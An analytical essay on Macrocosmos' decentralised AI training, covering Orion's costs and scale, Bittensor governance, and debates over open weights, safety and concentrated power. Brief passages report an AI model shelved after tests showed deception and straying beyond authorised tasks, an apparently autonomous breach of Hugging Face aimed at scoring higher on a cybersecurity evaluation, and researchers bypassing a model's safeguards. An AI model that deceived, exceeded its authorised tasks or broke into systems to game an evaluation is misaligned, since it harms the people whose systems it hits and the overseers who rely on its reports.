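However, the two sets of hardware deliver different amounts of computing. In the 16-bit arithmetic commonly used for training, Nvidia rates an A100 at 312 trillion operations a second (0.312 petaFLOP/s) and a B200 at about 2,250 trillion (2.25 petaFLOP/s).

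| | Orion replica | Covenant-72B participant |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 16 A100 chips, linked by the internet | One server with 8 B200 chips |
| Rent per hour | $20 | $50 |
| Total memory | 1,280 GB | about 1,440 GB |
| Peak speed | 5 petaFLOP/s | 18 petaFLOP/s |
| Rent per petaFLOP/s-hour at peak | about $4.00 | about $2.80 |

Orion had a lower entry price but cost more per unit of peak computing power. At Orion's average utilisation of 30.8%, each petaFLOP/s-hour of actual training cost about $13. A B200 server at $50 an hour would cost less than that if it used more than about 21% of its peak speed. The server also has more memory than an Orion replica, so a model that fits on the replica would probably fit on the server.

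The entry price matters more to someone who owns one chip. An individual could contribute to an Orion-style run with a single A100 at $1.25 an hour, a fortieth of the price of the B200 server. That chip would hold a sixteenth of the model, so it would need 15 others to train anything. Such chips would suit the network of many small contributions that Macrocosmos wants to build, but the company supplied all the machines for this run itself.

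In its June post, Macrocosmos made the stronger claim that Orion had trained on "heterogeneous" hardware at "30% of the cost" of centralised methods. But all of Orion's chips were 80 GB A100s, and Cruz lists mixed hardware as future work. The post gives no calculation for the 30%, and the comparison with Covenant-72B, $20 against $50, gives 40%.

Orion's scattered chips work at 65% of the speed of chips in one place, so they need about one and a half times as many chip-hours for the same training. If the claimed 30% refers to the total bill as a share of the centralised one, each chip-hour would have to cost about a fifth of the centralised price. Orion's chips rent for $1.25 an hour, so equivalent chips in a single data centre would have to rent for about $6.40, a high price for a chip released in 2020. If the 30% refers only to hourly rent, the comparison price is about $4.20, and the saving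 on the finished job is 54% instead of 70%.

The 65% also changed meaning as it spread. TAO Daily presented it as performance "at the model quality level", although it measures only speed.

Cruz's target of 10% to 20% of centralised cost is harder still, but possible on paper. He says interruptible rentals can cost up to 90% less than reserved ones. A chip at a tenth of the usual price and 65% of the usual speed would do the work for about 15% of the cost. Interruptions, synchronisation and Macrocosmos' margin could then add no more than 5 percentage points. Orion did not use interruptible rentals, so it offers no evidence on how much work the interruptions would waste.

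### The distance from the frontier

TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* says that Orion beat Covenant-72B "across every meaningful dimension" and was the largest decentralised run ever announced. Orion had more parameters, but the size of a training run also depends on how many tokens the model is trained on. At six operations per parameter per token, Orion took about 6.6 × 10²⁰ operations. INTELLECT-1, an earlier decentralised model from Prime Intellect, had a tenth as many parameters but trained on a trillion tokens, which took 6 × 10²² operations, about 90 times as many.

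Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest decentralised training runs had used about a thousandth of the computation behind frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. Orion used only about a millionth of Grok 4's total, which was roughly 5 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations. If Orion had finished training on 2 trillion tokens, it would still have used only about 1/400 as much computation as Grok 4, a 2025 model.

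Epoch AI judged it technically feasible to train at frontier scale over the internet by combining existing methods of compression and infrequent synchronisation. It also found that decentralised runs had been growing about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with five-fold for frontier training. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

It doubted that decentralised projects could gather enough chips to keep growing at that rate. The world had the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s, and the largest single data centres held less than 2% of them, so a great deal of computing power existed elsewhere. Epoch AI looked at two earlier networks to judge how much of it a decentralised project might attract:

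- Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, could at its peak have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. That is roughly the scale of GPT-4's generation of models.
- Bitcoin's miners have about $30 billion of equipment and infrastructure. The same money would buy an AI site of about one gigawatt, enough for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations, which would still have been at the frontier in 2025.

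Epoch AI drew a more limited lesson from Bitcoin than Macrocosmos did in 2024, using it only to judge how much money a decentralised network can attract. On that basis, it saw room for these networks to grow 30-fold to 3,000-fold, but did not expect them to catch up with the frontier this decade. If they keep publishing their weights, they could still produce larger open models, though these would trail the frontier.

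### Whether large firms gain more

The physical limits that Cruz describes do affect large companies. In *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, Shilov (2026) reports that power and cooling are pushing clusters of more than 100,000 chips beyond single data centres. Google, Cisco and Marvell are developing networks to link sites in different regions. Large companies can split training across sites without giving any of it to strangers.

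Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical company that splits one training run across 23 sites with a combined 10 gigawatts of power. The sites exchange gradients over 4,800 km of private fibre. The network costs about $410 million, less than 1% of what the data centres cost to build, and adds at most five days to a 100-day run. Each link carries 6 petabits a second, about seven million times the median upload speed in Orion. Google had already divided the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings, and Nvidia had trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

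Epoch AI expects companies to prefer training on a single campus while they can find the power, because splitting a run across sites adds complexity and points of failure. Once they spread out, distributed training helps them build larger models too. The technique by itself therefore does not favour small developers.

Squires had answered this point in his interview with Kassab. He said that researchers at Google DeepMind regarded distributed training as a "sustaining innovation", one that helps an established company improve what it already does. Macrocosmos saw it as a disruptive innovation, which people first dismiss as impossible and later regard as inevitable. Squires compared distributed training to cloud computing and expected many more models to be trained in a fully distributed way in the 2030s.

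A disruptive product usually starts with customers whom established firms neglect, and a hospital that wants a 70-billion-parameter model fits that description better than a frontier lab does. To keep such customers, Macrocosmos needs a cost advantage that larger firms cannot easily copy. Yet its plan relies on cloud companies for much of its idle computing capacity, and DeepMind and Meta have done significant research of their own on distributed training. If that capacity proves valuable, its owners could sell training on it directly. Macrocosmos' best protection is its experience of coordinating many chip owners at once, which no single cloud company needs to do.

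Volunteer projects are another alternative. In 2026 a developer who signs as Vxtzq released the design for a community-trained model under a permissive open-source licence. According to its model card, CrowdGPT's *Crowd-v1*, the model has about 657 million parameters and starts with random weights, so it cannot write coherent text until participants train it. CrowdGPT asks people to contribute computing power to an open model, which is closer to Macrocosmos' 2024 argument than liquid training is. But the model is about 150 times smaller than Orion's, and CrowdGPT had yet to show that volunteers would train it.

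### Customers and node counts

In the April interview, Cruz said he wanted IOTA to have 5,000 active nodes, or participating machines, by the middle of 2026, enough to train models of about 70 billion parameters. It had about 500, according to TAO Daily's *Training AI Without Data Centres*. He wanted models above 100 billion parameters to follow within a year to 18 months. He also said that start-ups had already committed to becoming the first paying customers in the second half of the year. In June, Macrocosmos promised pilot customers in the same period.

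Training time depends on the type of node as well as the number. By the guideline of 20 tokens per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model needs 1.4 trillion tokens. 5,000 A100s running at 30% of their peak speed could finish the training in about two weeks. The graphics processor in a basic Mac mini performs around 4 trillion operations a second, so 5,000 of those would need about three years at the same utilisation.

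Orion reached 100 billion parameters ahead of Cruz's schedule, but only for two days and on 48 chips the company had chosen. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public announcement of the network reaching 5,000 nodes or of a named pilot customer. Companies often keep pilots private, so some may have begun. Without a customer's bill or a finished model, the claim that IOTA trains more cheaply than a data centre is still based on Macrocosmos' own projections.

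## Safety, concentrated power and the critics, 2025 to 2026

If decentralised training became as cheap and capable as Macrocosmos hopes, many more people could build powerful AI. The company's supporters want this because a few firms would no longer decide who gets to use and develop the technology. People who worry about AI's dangers have reason to fear it, because it would be harder to stop anyone from building or releasing a dangerous model.

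### What Macrocosmos has written about safety

In a short passage on security and ethics in the 2024 white paper, Macrocosmos and its co-authors describe their precautions in running the Subnet 9 contest. Miners uploaded weights but no code, which limited the harm a rogue miner could do to anyone who downloaded a model. The authors used free, public data to avoid privacy problems and showed results such as the network's loss on live dashboards.

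These measures protected the contest and the people in it. The data rule was hard to enforce because validators saw only the finished model. The paper also discusses other risks to the contest, but not what someone might do with a model the contest produced. Validators ran a preliminary check on each entry, but only for repetitive text.

This omission mattered little in practice in 2024 because the best Subnet 9 models trailed Mistral-7B, which anyone could already download. It matters more for a company that wants to train models with 100 billion parameters or more.

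Macrocosmos has also covered alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, on its blog. On 29 October 2025 it published a conversation with Austin McCaffrey of Aurelius, the project on Subnet 37, and a week later McCaffrey's introduction to the problem. Hosting a guest does not commit Squires or Cruz to any position on misuse, loss of control or regulation.

### The argument from power

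Two essays from mid-2026 make the case against concentrated AI without mentioning Bittensor. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. But he objects that a handful of companies now decide, in the name of safety, who can work at the frontier and which research is permissible. His example is an Anthropic policy under which its product could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competing model. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticised it, but Konwinski's concern was that the company had assumed the decision was its to make.

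In *I argued with the father of open source for 2 years*, Siegel (2026) worries more about people who depend on closed models. A doctor or judge cannot examine how such a model reached its answer. If the answer is different a year later, they cannot tell whether the world changed or the vendor changed the model. Siegel, who co-founded the investment firm Two Sigma, therefore wants developers to publish the code and data that produced a model as well as its weights. He calls openness that a company can switch off at will "a favor".

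The Subnet 9 contest was only partly open by Siegel's standard, because winners could keep their training code and data private. The ban on uploading code does not justify that, because miners could have published their training code separately without any validator having to run it.

Konwinski wants a research commons with frontier-scale computing power, funded by governments, philanthropists and companies. Siegel asks for public computing grants and a rule that AI built with public money is open by default. Neither writer proposes funding open AI with a token, the way Bittensor does with TAO, so their plans depend on politics and goodwill rather than on the token's price.

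Bittensor's supporters present the argument for open AI as a reason to invest in the network. TAO Daily's *Why Bittensor Is the Open-Source Counterweight to a Trillion-Dollar AI Cartel* criticizes Anthropic for announcing a model called Claude Mythos and then declining to release it, and predicts that open AI will win as Linux did. It compares Bittensor's market value of $3 billion with Nvidia's $5 trillion and calls the gap "the trade".

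### The June restrictions on Anthropic's models

A better example for the argument from power came in June 2026, when the US government restricted two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic released both on 9 June, and they shared an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on defensive cybersecurity.

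On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that the order applied worldwide and even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The firm considered it novel to treat an AI model, or remote access to one, as subject to export controls.

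Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models, including China's Kimi K2.7, could do the same. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent legal process, which it said the government had not followed.

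The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flagged more harmless requests. According to Bove (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the decision to lift the controls by saying the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests.

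All of Fable's users lost access for more than two weeks because of a single government letter. This supports the claim that access to closed AI depends on a few decisions, although here the government made the decision and the company opposed it. A hospital running downloaded weights on its own machines would not have lost its model. But if the flaw had been serious, the order would also have cut off attackers within hours.

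### The argument from risk

No order can withdraw a model once its weights are public, because people may have copied them anywhere and the copies keep working whatever flaws the developer later discovers. Anthropic could add a filter to Fable because every request passed through systems it controlled. The developer of a published model can release a corrected version but cannot make anyone switch to it. Siegel accepts part of this objection, acknowledging that released software provides a capability that a research paper only describes.

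Decentralized training is also harder to regulate, because a few companies with enormous data centres are easier to oversee than thousands of small participants. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made this point in *Import AI 409* in April 2025, writing that much AI policy assumes very few organisations can gather enough computing power to train powerful systems. He was discussing INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that Prime Intellect was training with 18 contributors in America, Australia and northern Europe. He thought that if such models proved good and useful, "loose federations" of organisations might join the frontier labs in building powerful AI.

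In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, limit how quickly AI could be used to improve itself, and place outside evaluators inside AI companies. An evaluator could sit in Macrocosmos' office and inspect the orchestrator that runs IOTA. But in a permissionless contest, miners train on their own machines, and an evaluator might not know who they are.

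Current decentralised runs are too small to make this objection urgent, and in Orion's case the authorities could have contacted the data centres' operators. The objection applies more strongly to the network Macrocosmos wants to build, in which strangers would own thousands of the machines.

### Who could stop a dangerous model

In late September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not quite met its bar for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*). Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that tests had found more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

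Anthropic intervened earlier in the process, delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted to guard the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later ones.

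Managers at both companies had the authority to stop the work, but nobody had that authority over the miners on Subnet 9 in 2024. Macrocosmos could change the rules of the contest or close it, but the miners controlled their own machines, and copies of published models would have remained. The payment rule also discouraged caution, because miners earned nothing from a worrying model if they held it back.

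IOTA gives Macrocosmos much more control, because the orchestrator assigns the work. The company stopped Orion after two days to save money and could have done the same for safety. This central control fits badly with the ideal of a network that nobody owns, but it also makes it possible to halt a run. If Macrocosmos handed the orchestrator's job to the miners, stopping a run would require agreement among strangers who earn money by continuing it.

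Token holders could make the work less profitable by selling the subnet's alpha, but miners with another source of money could carry on.

### Whether closed labs are safer

Siegel replies that closed models leak, that users get around their safeguards, and that concentration is a danger in itself. Anthropic concedes some of this. It wrote in its June statement that no developer could currently make a model perfectly resistant to bypasses, and that someone would probably find a bypass that unlocked a wide range of dangerous abilities. Its need to guard its weights better before training another model suggests that it also takes theft seriously.

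According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said in July that a security breach at Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Axios describes the breach as part of an autonomous effort to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation.

Leaks and bypassed filters narrow the difference between closed and open models, but a company can try to prevent leaks and repair filters, whereas publication deliberately gives everyone the whole model. Siegel is more persuasive when he asks how much risk an open model adds to what is already available. By that test, a decentralised model adds very little if it is less capable than models people can already download.

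A different objection is that voluntary restraint depends on the firms that profit from the race. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) responds to an essay in which Amodei proposed slowing AI development. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine but expects Anthropic to revise its commitments if they get in its way. He also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent. Supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires the banks to accept them. Evaluators at an AI company would have the same skills as its staff and possibly much lower pay, so many would apply for jobs there.

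Karpf wants stronger government enforcement, which a permissionless network would make harder. His distrust of the labs therefore offers Macrocosmos only limited support. Amodei also wants binding rules and argues that any federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas.

### How concentrated Bittensor is

Bittensor can disperse power over AI only if a few people do not control the network itself. Lui and Sun examined this using daily snapshots from March 2023 to 12 February 2025, which contain about 6.7 million records from 121,567 wallets. They measured how unequally each subnet's stake and rewards were distributed, and compared miners' rewards with their stake.

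The Gini coefficient is 0 when every wallet holds the same amount and close to 1 when a single wallet holds nearly everything. Across the subnets, it averaged 0.98 for stake and 0.76 for rewards. In the median subnet, the top 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake but received about 24% of the rewards.

In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets held a majority of the stake. Such a group could decide which miners got paid, but this would not give it control over models that miners had already published.

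Larger and older subnets were less concentrated, which suggests that the problem may ease as a subnet grows. Wallets also don't correspond exactly to people, since one person can own several and a validator may hold stake for many backers.

The data end the day before Bittensor introduced alpha tokens, which gave more influence over a subnet's income to anyone who could buy or sell a lot of its alpha.

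### Why Covenant AI left

A dispute over that influence broke out on 9 April 2026, when Covenant AI announced it was leaving Bittensor. Covenant ran three subnets and had trained Covenant-72B, the model that Cruz compared with Orion. Its founder, Sam Dare, called Bittensor's governance "decentralization theatre", according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026).

Three people jointly manage the account that approves Bittensor's upgrades. Dare claimed that Jacob Steeves, the network's co-founder, effectively controlled this group and made changes whenever he wanted. He also accused Steeves of suspending payments to Covenant's subnets, removing its power to moderate its own channels, declaring its infrastructure obsolete and selling tokens to pressure the team.

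Steeves replied the next day that he had no power to suspend payments. In The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), he said he had sold some of his alpha because Covenant's subnets were not running. The sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams and affected payments just as anyone else's would. He admitted temporarily stopping Dare from deleting posts that he described as honest criticism. He did not respond to the claim that he controlled upgrades.

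Many people in the Bittensor community suspected Dare's motives. TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* reports that he sold subnet tokens worth about 37,000 TAO, or $10 million, within hours of his announcement. TAO fell from about $337 to a low of $262, and the miners and investors who had backed his subnets lost money. Another subnet owner claimed that Steeves had built the first versions of two of those subnets and given them to Dare. TAO Daily also reports that even some of Dare's harshest critics thought his governance concerns had some validity.

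The two men disagree about whether Steeves had special powers. But a large holder can change the payments to another team's subnets by selling tokens, without any special access, and Steeves says his own sales had this effect.

Macrocosmos depends on the same system and has close ties to one side of the dispute. Steeves co-wrote the 2024 white paper under his online name, "Const". After Covenant left, he proposed linking ownership of a subnet to how long its team commits its tokens. He also wanted to revive a plan to let alpha holders elect the team that manages a subnet. That plan would give holders on Subnet 9 a vote that Macrocosmos has not offered them, but if votes were weighted by holdings, the largest investors would have the most say.

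### What decentralised training adds to open weights

People who want an alternative to closed models can already download strong open-weight models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in early December. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI had estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

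These gaps limit what one lab can achieve by pausing. Six weeks is about half of the three-month lead Raschka found, and Amodei called a delay of that length "very substantial". Open models may soon match a closed model's dangerous abilities even without decentralised training.

No decentralised run has come close to this level. A hospital that wants a private model could download an existing one, fine-tune it and run it on its own machines. That would probably be cheaper and give a better result than pretraining a new model on IOTA.

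Decentralised training could still be useful as insurance. As Siegel points out, the companies that publish weights have not promised to keep doing so for their most capable models. If they stopped, models already downloaded would still work but would gradually fall behind newer ones. A decentralised network could replace their releases only if it had the ability and money to train a competitive model. Macrocosmos has not yet trained one, and leasing IOTA for private models would not guarantee the public a replacement.
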